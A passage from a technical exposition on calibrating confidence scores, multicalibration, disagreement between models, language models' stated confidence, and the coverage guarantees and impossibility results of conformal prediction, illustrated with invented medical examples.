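The scores of 0.60 and 0.50 are much too low, but they separate right answers from wrong ones as well as 0.99 and 0.59 do. A developer with labelled answers could correct them by changing every 0.60 to 0.99 and every 0.50 to 0.59. Such a conversion can't make the constant score separate right answers from wrong ones, because it would change every 0.95 to the same new number.

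Evaluators often test confidence scores by grouping outputs with similar scores, but they could just as well group questions by topic or language. In *On the Richness of Calibration*, Höltgen and Williamson (2023) trace the habit of grouping by score partly to weather forecasting, where evaluators had the forecasts and the outcomes but not the information behind the forecasts. They point out that testing a score for one exact input would take many outcomes for that input, and evaluators seldom have more than one or two, so every calibration test relies on some grouping.

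In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman explains that someone who knows only a calibrated score can't do better than to treat it as the true probability. But hospitals usually employ doctors because they know things that a model doesn't, so ordinary calibration may not be enough for them. Hullman also notes that some algorithms can produce calibrated forecasts, for example by adding random noise, even against an opponent who picks each outcome to make them fail. Calibration therefore doesn't show that the forecasts are well informed.

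### What a score means for one person

Writers on algorithmic fairness often ask for calibration *within groups*. A risk tool is calibrated within racial groups if, among people with the same score, the share who reoffend is the same for each group and matches the score. Many of these writers say a score then "means the same thing" for people of different races. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration can't guarantee this, because each person belongs to many groups.

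Hu imagines a tool that gives a score of 8, meaning 80%, to people in eight equally large groups. The actual rates are:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Every row averages 80%, so the score of 8 is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together. It isn't calibrated by sex, because the men average 92.5% and the women 67.5%. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her probability is 80% if she is judged as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if she is judged as a woman, and 70% if she is judged by race, age and sex together.

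Anyone who says that calibration by race determines what Emily's score means therefore assumes that race is the right reference class for her and for everyone else with a score. Hu adds that if people could work out each person's right class, calibration within groups would be unnecessary, because they could look up the frequency in that class.

Calibrating the scores within *every* group would avoid the choice, but Hu says only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group. If a predictor makes any errors, the people it was wrong about form a group in which its scores don't match the outcomes. This argument resembles Dutant and Olsson's proof about reliable processes, and Salmon's restriction blocks it in the same way, because nobody can pick out that group before knowing the outcomes. Scores that equalled the true frequency for each full description of a person would be calibrated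 in every group the descriptions could define. But nobody has enough data to find such scores, so in practice Emily will always belong to some groups that nobody has checked.

### Correcting scores group by group

Computer scientists have responded by checking many groups at once. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced *multicalibration*, which starts from a chosen collection of groups that may overlap. Scores are multicalibrated to within ε if, for every group S in the collection,

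|average of s(x) in S − share of right answers in S| ≤ ε.

The collection has to include groups defined partly by the scores, such as "questions about rare diseases that got a score of 0.8". Höltgen and Williamson show why with a predictor that gives 0 to every case whose outcome is 1, and 1 to every case whose outcome is 0. If half the cases in each group have an outcome of 1, the average prediction matches the average outcome in every group, even though every prediction is as wrong as possible.

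A developer can reach multicalibration by repeating a simple repair:

1. Find a group S in which the average score differs from the share of right answers by more than ε.
2. Add the difference, Δ, to every score in the group.
3. Check all the groups again, and stop when none of them fails.

If μ is the group's share of all cases, each repair lowers the Brier score by exactly μΔ². The medical model with a score of 0.95 on every question has a Brier score of 0.0475. Its scores for rare questions, a tenth of the total, are 0.36 too high, so correcting them lowers the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.36², or about 0.0130. Raising its scores for common questions by 0.04 lowers the Brier score by another 0.9 × 0.04², or about 0.0014. The result is 0.0331, the Brier score in the table above for scores of 0.99 on common questions and 0.59 on rare ones.

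Correcting one group can create errors in another that overlaps it, so the developer may have to correct the same group more than once. But the process has to end. If every group contains at least a share μ of the cases, each correction lowers the Brier score by more than με². The score starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(με²) corrections.

This doesn't settle the Lisbon doctor's question about drug interactions, which she asked in Portuguese. Suppose the developer starts with a score of 0.95 for every question and lowers the scores for Portuguese questions to 0.80 to match the test results. The scores for drug interaction questions are then about 0.03 too low on average, so the developer raises them, and the doctor's question ends up with a score of about 0.83. The calculation from the odds for each feature gave 0.91. Both figures are compatible with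 the averages for the two larger groups, because only three test questions belong to both groups. Hu says that multicalibration makes progress on what a score means only to the extent that it gets closer to solving the reference class problem.

### When two models disagree

Computer scientists use the term *model multiplicity* for disagreements between equally accurate models, like the one between the two intensive-care models. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) cites another medical example. Guidelines recommended aspirin for people at high risk of heart disease but not for those at low risk, and doctors could choose among three validated risk scores. For at least 60% of the people who might have received aspirin, the advice depended on which score the doctor used.

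Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that two models can't keep disagreeing on many cases if people are willing to test them. The cases on which the models disagree form a group, and the outcomes in that group are evidence against at least one of the models:

1. Suppose the predictions of models A and B differ by more than ε on a share α of all cases.
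2. Separate the cases where A's prediction is higher from those where B's is higher. At least one of these two sets contains α/2 or more of all cases. Call it D.
3. In D, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε.
4. The frequency of the outcome in D can't be within ε/2 of both averages, so at least one model is wrong by ε/2 or more on average.
5. Correct that model by adding the difference to its predictions in D. Its Brier score falls by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8.
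6. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of cases.

The two intensive-care models that Lemeshow and colleagues compared would fail this test. Their predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points for 19.8% of 11,320 patients. The same model must have given the higher prediction for at least half of those patients, or about 1,120. The death rate in that group would have a margin of error of at most three points, and comparing it with the predictions would show that at least one model was wrong by 10 points or more on average. Both models had passed the overall checks because those checks did not test this group separately.

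Researchers still find model multiplicity in practice because they usually pick the best model from a restricted family, such as decision trees of limited depth. The corrected model doesn't have to belong to that family. The correction does need data that neither model was trained on.

Roth and Tolbert later worked through an example in which both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1. The goal is for their predictions to agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. They calculate that the number of rounds scales as 0.1/0.05³, or 800, and that the procedure needs at most 34,000 samples. They call this sample size entirely reasonable for a large prediction problem.

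However, these formulas leave out constant factors. The explicit limit in the 2023 paper allows up to 25,600 rounds for the same starting point. Its explicit sample bound, which relies on a cruder method, requires about a billion cases to guarantee that the models disagree on no more than 10% of new cases. Both limits are worst cases, and a real pair of models might need far fewer rounds and cases. The figures of 800 and 34,000 are useful for seeing how the requirements grow, but a hospital shouldn't use them to decide how much data to collect.

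### The cases left over

Even if the procedure succeeds, the models may disagree substantially on up to 5% of cases. The philosopher Konstantin Genin asked what a person called Kasey should think if his case is one of these. Roth and colleagues reply that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They can promise only that few people are in his position, so an institution could send those cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person.

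This is sensible advice for an institution that has two models and can see where they disagree. But even a small leftover share of cases can include many of the important ones. Rare conditions make up 10% of the medical model's questions, so a leftover 5% of all questions could include half of those about rare conditions.

Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right. Roth and colleagues imagine a forecaster who knows only the date and gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Each day may really have a 50% chance, or God may have chosen half the days at random before time began, making rain certain on those days and impossible on the others. Records of past rain can't distinguish these possibilities. Two forecasters who always say 50% agree from the start, so the procedure stops before testing either one. The same would happen with two systems that gave every answer from the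 medical model a score of 0.95.

Chang and colleagues seem to claim too much when they present the method as a solution to the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert concede that the individual case remains unsolved. Suppose one set of scores gives 0.83 to drug-interaction questions in Portuguese and another gives 0.91. Only 3 of the 2,000 test questions are of this kind, so if the two sets agree everywhere else, they disagree on 0.15% of the test. The procedure would not resolve a disagreement that small, and the Lisbon doctor would still have two different scores.

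### Answering only above a threshold

Even a badly calibrated score can help a user decide which outputs to accept. In *selective answering*, a model abstains when its score is below some threshold t. Evaluators then report two numbers:

- the answer rate, P(s(x) ≥ t)
- the accuracy of the accepted answers, P(Y = 1 | s(x) ≥ t).

If the medical model gives scores of 0.99 on common questions and 0.59 on rare ones, a threshold of 0.9 makes it answer the 1,800 common questions and abstain on the 200 rare ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 95% to 99%, and its errors fall from 100 to 18, but it also withholds 118 right answers. The badly calibrated scores of 0.60 and 0.50 would give the same result with a threshold of 0.55. If the model gives every question a score of 0.95, a threshold can only make it answer all of them or none.

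A developer who reports only the accuracy of accepted answers can make almost any model look good by setting a high threshold. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixes the error rate a user will tolerate and measures how many questions a system must reject to meet it. It tests each language model together with a separate program that predicts the model's errors, so a less accurate model can do well if its errors are easy to predict.

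The 99% is still an average, but it covers only accepted answers, so a user who receives one can start from 99% instead of 95%.

### How well language models judge their own answers

The two main ways to get a confidence score from a language model are to ask it to state its confidence as a percentage and to calculate a score from the probabilities it assigns to its tokens. Users of commercial models often can't see these probabilities, so many studies test stated confidence.

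ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

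Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was also the most accurate model, at 82.7%. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every question, its Brier score would have been about 0.143, so its confidence did help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But this is a fairly easy test of that ability, because a model can do well just by noticing which questions are unknowable. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.105.

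Stated confidence has been much less informative in other tests. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, and three of them (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o) tended to state *higher* confidence when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and hardly varied, so it was much like the constant score of 0.95. A stated score was a better indicator of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right. This was one unusual task, and the same models' confidence may be more informative on others.

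Small models are often extremely overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Token probabilities were also too high, but by a smaller margin. Gemma 3 4B was right 15.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.78 for its stated confidence and 0.50 for its token probabilities.

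*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examined how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answer is right and whether it later chooses to commit to that answer or abstain. In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted commitment much better than it predicted correctness. After the researchers removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with calibrated token probabilities, the remainder still predicted commitment but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. Stated confidence also predicted commitment better than correctness in four reasoning models.

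*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split inside models. A model represents information as long lists of numbers, and a direction in the space of these numbers can correspond to some property. The paper identified one direction that gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer was right, and another that controlled the stated confidence. The two were almost at right angles, so a change along one would barely affect the other. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration considerably. At least some of the overconfidence therefore arises because the stated confidence doesn't reflect information already in the model.

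A recent study of mathematics shows how a model can be badly calibrated and still rank its chances usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then spent about three weeks working on them. The researchers excluded 13 that had already been solved or were defectively stated. The model settled 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, while its average forecast was 61.7%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

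Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use that ranking to choose what to work on, although nine successes are too few to measure it well (the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1). The model made these forecasts before the work began, so they don't show how well it could judge a finished proof.

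### Predicting another model's mistakes

A model may have no special advantage in judging its own answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict each other's success as well as their own on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. When the input included the answers being judged, Qwen's predictions were more accurate than Llama's for both models, probably because Qwen had more of the relevant knowledge. When the input was only the questions, the two models' predictions were about equally accurate. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, but always predicting success would have done as well, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly.

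The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models. On unseen MMLU questions, it predicted whether Llama3.1-8B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.890 and an ECE of 0.023. For Gemma3-27B, the figures were 0.865 and 0.029. Asking for a percentage without this training gave AUROCs of 0.805 and 0.738, respectively, with an ECE of 0.160 for both. In selective answering, with errors limited to 5% of accepted answers, the trained predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own token-based confidence. Its calibration didn't carry over fully to other sets of questions, but the researchers could repair it with labels for 5% of the new set.

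Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, predict a model's success from the question alone. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, each rated from 0 to "5+". A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers added a rating for how hard each answer was to guess. For each of 15 models, they trained a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from these ratings whether the model would answer correctly.

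They compared it with a predictor based on the words in the question and with a language model fine-tuned for the purpose. The average AUROCs were:

| Basis for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Words in the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Ratings of the question's demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

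The predictions based on demand ratings were also well calibrated, with an average expected calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. They are much better than a single accuracy figure, but they are still group frequencies in a sense, because two questions with the same ratings get the same probability even if the model always answers one correctly and always fails on the other.

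The column for new benchmarks is the relevant one for a user whose question doesn't resemble any existing benchmark. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones. At 0.71, the predictor would rank a randomly chosen question that o1 got wrong above one that it got right about 29% of the time.

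## Conformal prediction and why it cannot guarantee every input

Unlike these confidence scores, *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the 1990s, comes with a guarantee. It replaces a model's single answer with a *prediction set*, a set of candidate answers built to contain the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate. But the 90% is an average over inputs, and statisticians have proved that no useful method can guarantee it for every input without further assumptions.

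### An interval from 99 past errors

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. A model predicts the drop from the patient's record, and the doctor wants a range around the prediction that has a 90% chance of containing the actual drop. The simplest version of the method, *split conformal prediction*, needs some past patients whose results are known and whose data played no part in training the model. With 99 of these calibration patients, the steps are:

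1. Run the model on each of the 99 patients and record its error, the distance between the predicted drop and the actual one.
2. Rank the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest. Say it is 5 mmHg.
4. For a new patient, go 5 mmHg either side of the model's prediction. If the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg, the interval is 7 to 17 mmHg.

With n calibration patients and a target of 1 − α, the rule uses the error whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the rank exceeds n, the interval has to be infinite, so a finite 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration patients and a finite 99.5% interval needs at least 199.

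The proof is short. Assume that the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99 and that no two errors are equal. Now imagine ranking the new patient's error together with the others, which makes 100 errors in all. Exchangeability means that the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration errors are smaller, so it is below the 90th smallest of them and the interval contains the true drop. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration errors are smaller, and the interval misses. So

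P(the interval contains the true drop) = 90/100 = 90%.

Ties can only raise this probability. Statisticians call it *marginal coverage*, the probability that the set contains the truth, averaged over all inputs.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A bad model makes large errors, so the 90th smallest error is large and the interval is wide, but the interval still contains the true value 90% of the time.

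The method also works for answers that aren't numbers, such as diagnoses. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes it for any *score* s(x, y) that is higher when answer y looks less plausible for input x. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. For a diagnosis, the score could be 1 minus the probability that a model assigns to a disease. If the 90th smallest score were 0.96, the set for a new patient would contain every disease to which the model assigns a probability of at least 4%.

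A patient whose set contains just one disease shouldn't conclude that the diagnosis is 90% likely to be right. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis, which is right for 510 of them, and the other 400 get a longer list, which contains the right disease for 390. The sets contain the right disease for 900 patients, or 90%, but the single diagnoses are right only 85% of the time.

### What the 90% averages over

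The 90% is an average over the choice of calibration patients, the choice of new patient, and the new patient's response to the drug. By the time the doctor uses the interval, the calibration patients are fixed. If they happened to be unusually easy to predict, the 5 mmHg margin will be too small to cover 90% of later patients' responses.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate if the patients are independent draws from one distribution. Replace each calibration error with the share of all possible patients whose errors are smaller. This turns the errors into 99 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true coverage of the interval is the 90th smallest of them. That number has a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of

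√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 0.030.

The true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. It is below 85% for about 6% of calibration sets and above 95% for about 3%. With 999 calibration patients, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

A cautious developer can protect against an unlucky sample by using a larger error from it as the cutoff. If the cutoff is the 90th smallest of 99 errors, there is a 46% chance that the true coverage is below 90%. If it is the 95th smallest, the chance is 2.5%.

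These figures depend on the split method and on independent draws. *Full* conformal prediction refits the model with each candidate answer in turn instead of setting data aside. It has the same marginal coverage, but Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which close to 10% of large samples produce intervals that miss the true answer for every future patient. Their score is deliberately strange, and ordinary ones may do much better, but marginal coverage alone doesn't rule out such a result.

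### Coverage for one patient

Most patients would rather have *conditional coverage*, which holds the input fixed:

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every input x.

Here x is one patient's full record, Y is the actual drop and C(x) is the prediction set. The probability now averages only over the patient's response and the calibration sample. (For a question with one fixed answer, such as Bob's algebra problem, only the calibration sample and any randomness in the method are left.)

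Barber and colleagues point out that intervals with 95% marginal coverage can have 0% coverage for patients under 25. This could happen if those patients made up 5% of the total and the intervals were always right for everyone else. A doctor could then truthfully tell a 20-year-old that 95% of such intervals are right, but the patient would have no reason to trust the one they were given.

Less extreme differences in coverage are common, and their size depends on the score. Suppose the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mmHg for half of the patients and 4 mmHg for the other half, and the developer knows which half each patient belongs to. Given plenty of calibration data, three possible scores produce these margins and coverage rates:

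| How the developer sets the margin | Predictable half | Unpredictable half | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | ±5.1 mmHg, almost 100% | ±5.1 mmHg, 80% | 5.1 mmHg |
| In proportion to the standard deviation | ±1.6 mmHg, 90% | ±6.6 mmHg, 90% | 4.1 mmHg |
| To make the average as small as possible | ±2.2 mmHg, 97% | ±5.5 mmHg, 83% | 3.8 mmHg |

All three have a marginal coverage of 90%, but only margins in proportion to the standard deviation give 90% in both halves.

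Small prediction sets are more informative, so developers have good reason to want them. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove that the smallest average size comes from a score that is high when an answer has a low probability density for that input. They also note that this score narrows the intervals where outcomes vary most, which reduces coverage there. A developer who compares methods only by average size will therefore tend to pick one whose sets miss the true outcome more often for the least predictable patients.

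### Why no method can cover every input

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method has conditional coverage for every data distribution.

A method can have 90% conditional coverage and still be useless. For example, it could ignore the patient's record and roll a ten-sided die, returning an empty set on a 1 and every possible outcome otherwise. The returned set contains the truth 90% of the time for each patient, but it gives the doctor no information. The theorem implies that if exact inputs never repeat, any method with 90% conditional coverage for every distribution is just as uninformative.

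Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which runs as follows for a method that learns from 99 patients:

1. Let P be the real distribution of patients, and assume that the chance of meeting any exact record is zero. Take a method that has 90% conditional coverage for every distribution.
2. Pick any record x and any outcome y, however absurd, such as a drop of 90 mmHg.
3. Imagine another distribution, P′, that usually draws a patient from P but one time in a million produces record x with outcome y.
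4. Under P′, everyone with record x has outcome y. The method has conditional coverage for P′ too, so its set for x must contain y with probability at least 90%.
5. A sample of 99 patients from P′ has less than a 0.01% chance of including the odd patient. Without that patient, it is just a sample from P.
6. So when the data come from P, the set for x must still contain y with probability at least 89.99%.
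7. The odd patient could be one in a billion, or rarer still. The probability must therefore be at least 90%.

Since x and y could be anything, the method must include each possible outcome for each patient at least 90% of the time. If the outcome can be any number, the prediction set is infinitely large with probability at least 90%. More data won't help, because however large the sample, an unusual patient can be rare enough not to appear in it.

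The proof also rules out a method that gives narrow intervals for ordinary distributions and wide ones only for peculiar distributions like P′. A sample from P′ almost always looks exactly like a sample from P, so the method cannot use the sample to determine when to widen its intervals.

Split conformal prediction produces finite intervals, so it can't have conditional coverage for every distribution. It may still have conditional coverage for the actual distribution, as it does in the table when the margins are proportional to the standard deviation. A method might therefore achieve 90% coverage for each patient, even though the theorem rules out guaranteeing it.

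The theorem assumes that the method must work for every distribution, however outcomes relate to inputs, and that no single input has a positive probability. If inputs take only a few values, as when a record contains only a patient's sex and age band, a developer can calibrate separately for each value and get conditional coverage. Records with precise laboratory measurements take too many values for this.

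### The same result from hypothesis testing

Tibshirani and colleagues derive the impossibility from the theory of hypothesis tests, most of which predates conformal prediction by decades. They treat a prediction set as the result of running a test on every candidate answer. To test an answer y, they assume it is the new patient's outcome and check whether the 100 completed cases look exchangeable. They keep y in the set unless the test rejects exchangeability.

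Users want a prediction set to contain the true answer and to be small, and each of the two kinds of error in such a test affects one of these. A false alarm leaves out the true answer, so a false-alarm rate of at most 10% gives coverage of at least 90%. The test's *power* is its chance of rejecting a false hypothesis, which here means rejecting an answer picked at random from all the possibilities. A test with greater power rejects more of these answers, which makes the sets smaller.

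Charles Kraft published a limit on power in 1955 and credited it to Lucien Le Cam. Take all the distributions that the test should accept and all those that it should reject, along with mixtures within each group. If α is the false-alarm rate, then some distribution in the group to be rejected has

power ≤ α + d,

where d is the smallest distance between the two groups. (The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.)

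A guarantee of 90% conditional coverage at an input x must hold for every possible distribution of outcomes at x, including one where all outcomes are equally likely. The calibration data never include x, so they can't distinguish that case from any other. The test must therefore reject a randomly chosen answer no more than 10% of the time, whatever the true distribution at x. If there are finitely many possible answers, this means the prediction set must contain at least 90% of them on average. For a multiple-choice question with four options, that is an average of at least 3.6 options.

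The same limit applies when a user only wants to know whether a model's output is right. The possible answers are "right" and "wrong", and the set must contain each at least 90% of the time. It therefore contains both at least 80% of the time, and "right" alone at most 10% of the time, even if the model is almost always right.

Tibshirani and colleagues also give a new proof that every method with marginal coverage for all exchangeable distributions is a form of conformal prediction. A developer who wants marginal coverage while assuming only exchangeability must therefore use some form of conformal prediction.

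### Prompts made of text

The theorem about inputs that never repeat doesn't strictly apply to language models, because a prompt is a finite string of characters and the same prompt can occur twice. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to inputs that rarely repeat in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*. They call a distribution (ε/n, δ)-*indiscrete* if every set of inputs with total probability at least δ contains a subset whose probability is positive but at most ε/n, where n is the number of cases the method learns from.

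They prove that if a method has conditional coverage for every distribution and the answers are numbers, every set of inputs with a probability of at least δ contains an input whose prediction set is infinitely large with probability at least

1 − α − 2√ε.

Suppose a method learns from 10,000 prompts and ε is 0.0001, so a rare prompt is one with a probability of at most one in 100 million. For a 90% target, the formula gives 88%. If common prompts make up 20% of a service's traffic and all the others are this rare, the method can avoid this problem for at most 20% of the traffic, because any set of prompts that covers more must include rare ones.

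A simpler argument works for one prompt at a time and doesn't need numerical answers. Suppose an exact prompt has probability p. Changing its correct answer to y would change the data only if the prompt appeared among the n cases, which happens with probability at most np. A method with conditional coverage for every distribution must therefore include y with probability at least 1 − α − np. If α is 0.1, p is one in 100 million and n is 10,000, this minimum is 89.99%, practically the same as the 90% for an input that never repeats.

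The Lisbon doctor's question could easily be that rare, because she typed it in her own words with her patient's details. But if a short question turns up 50 times in 10,000 cases, a developer could calibrate on those 50 cases alone.

Real language is less arbitrary than the proof allows. Rewording a question usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a developer could reasonably calibrate on similar prompts. But this requires an assumption about which prompts are similar, and that assumption can fail badly. For example, two prompts may be identical except that one gives a dose in milligrams and the other in micrograms, and the correct answers may be completely different.

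### Every subgroup above a certain size

Barber and colleagues looked for a compromise between average coverage and coverage for each patient by requiring 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. This would rule out 0% coverage for patients under 25 if they were a tenth of all patients, but would still allow poor coverage for a few rare types of patient.

An easy way to get 95% coverage in every subgroup containing at least 10% of patients is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The intervals then miss at most 0.5% of patients. Even if all of them belonged to one subgroup containing 10% of the population, the intervals would miss only 5% of that subgroup. In general, to get coverage of 1 − α in every subgroup with a share of at least δ, it is enough to aim for 1 − αδ overall.

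This seems wasteful, because it widens everyone's interval to protect a subgroup that may not exist. But Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it has to work for every distribution. Let L(c) be the smallest average length of intervals that cover a share c of outcomes overall, for someone who already knows the distribution. If inputs never repeat, any method that achieves the subgroup guarantee has an average length of at least

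the minimum over t from 0 to 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − tα) × L(1 − tαδ).

The variable t allows for methods that sometimes return an empty set and otherwise use wider intervals. The fraction is at least 1 − α, and L(1 − tαδ) is at least L(1 − αδ). So with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the average length is at least 95% of the length needed for 99.5% coverage overall.

The width of such intervals depends on how the errors are distributed. Barber and colleagues describe the intervals as extremely wide, but if the errors are normal with the same spread for everyone, a 99.5% interval is only about 43% wider than a 95% one. The difference can be far greater when the errors include occasional extreme values. Protecting smaller subgroups also requires much more data. For every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of patients, the target rises to 99.95% overall, which requires at least 1,999 calibration patients to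 produce a finite interval.

The result applies to every possible subgroup, including groups of patients with nothing in common. A patient is more likely to care about coverage among similar patients, and a developer can produce better intervals by choosing a limited set of groups in advance.

### What assumptions make possible

Conditional coverage is much easier to achieve if the developer can assume something about the distribution. For instance, if the model's errors have the same distribution for every input, the same margin is right for every patient, and split conformal prediction comes close to conditional coverage with enough calibration data.

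A weaker assumption is *smoothness*, meaning that patients with similar records have similar distributions of outcomes. A developer can then estimate each patient's interval from the most similar patients in the data. As the amount of data grows, the developer can use patients who are more and more similar, and coverage for each patient approaches the target. Barber and colleagues cite Lei and Wasserman among those who have proved results of this kind. But these results describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, so they don't guarantee 90% coverage for any particular amount of data.

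Stronger assumptions can give exact conditional coverage with a small sample. Tibshirani and colleagues use the example of ordinary linear regression, in which the average outcome is a linear function of the inputs and the errors are normal with a constant spread. The textbook prediction interval then has exactly the stated coverage at every input. With a single input such as age, its margin is

t × σ̂ × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

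where σ̂ is the estimated spread of the errors, x̄ is the average age in the sample and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution.

This interval depends heavily on its assumptions where data are scarce. In a sample of 99 patients with an average age of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 years, the margin for a 20-year-old is only about 2% wider than the margin for a 50-year-old. The difference is so small because the method assumes the same straight line holds at every age. If the drug works differently in people under 25 and the sample contains hardly any of them, the interval could miss almost all of their outcomes, and the doctor would see little sign of the problem in the data.

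## Guarantees for groups and types of input

A developer who worries about patients under 25 can collect results from enough of those patients and calibrate on them alone, without needing a guarantee for every possible record. A new patient under 25 is exchangeable with the others in that group, so the usual argument about ranks gives 90% coverage within it.

### Separate calibration for each group

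Suppose the invented medical model ranks several answers to each question, an answer's score is its rank, and the target is 90% coverage. The right answer ranked first for 1,900 of the 2,000 test questions. If the developer calibrates on all 2,000 together, the 1,801st smallest score is 1, so every prediction set contains only the first answer. These sets contain the right answer for 95% of questions overall, but for only 59% of the rare ones.

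Calibrating separately doesn't change the lists for common questions. For the 200 rare questions, the cutoff is the 181st smallest score. If that score is 4, every rare question gets a list of four answers, and at least 90% of these lists will contain the right one. The doctor gets a less specific output, but the guarantee now applies to rare conditions.

The guarantee also requires more data. For a score without ties, the true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for a group with 1,800 calibration questions, and 2.1 points for a group with 200. To make coverage as stable for the rare group as for the common one, the developer would need 1,800 rare questions, or about 18,000 questions in the usual mix. Ten yes-or-no features would create 1,024 groups. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a useful 90% set, so the developer would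 need at least 9,216 cases even if they were spread evenly.

The Lisbon doctor's group, drug-interaction questions in Portuguese, has three. Its 90% prediction set has to contain every possible answer.

### Overlapping groups and other weightings

Separate calibration also requires groups that don't overlap, whereas the doctor's question belongs both to the Portuguese questions and to the drug-interaction questions. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to cover both at once. They start by rewriting conditional coverage. A method has exactly 1 − α coverage for every input if and only if

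E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f.

Here 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the prediction set contains the truth and 0 otherwise. The function f weights each input, so the equation requires the weighted average of coverage to equal 1 − α. If f is 1 for every input, this is marginal coverage. If f is 1 for Portuguese questions and 0 for all others, it is coverage among Portuguese questions. Weights can also vary gradually, for example by rising with a patient's age.

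No useful method can satisfy the equation for every f and every distribution, so Gibbs and his colleagues require it only for a chosen family of functions. For the doctor's question, the family could contain a constant, an indicator for Portuguese and an indicator for drug interactions, along with all their weighted sums. The method then works as follows:

1. Give each question its own threshold, made up of a base value plus an adjustment if the question is in Portuguese and another if it is about drug interactions.
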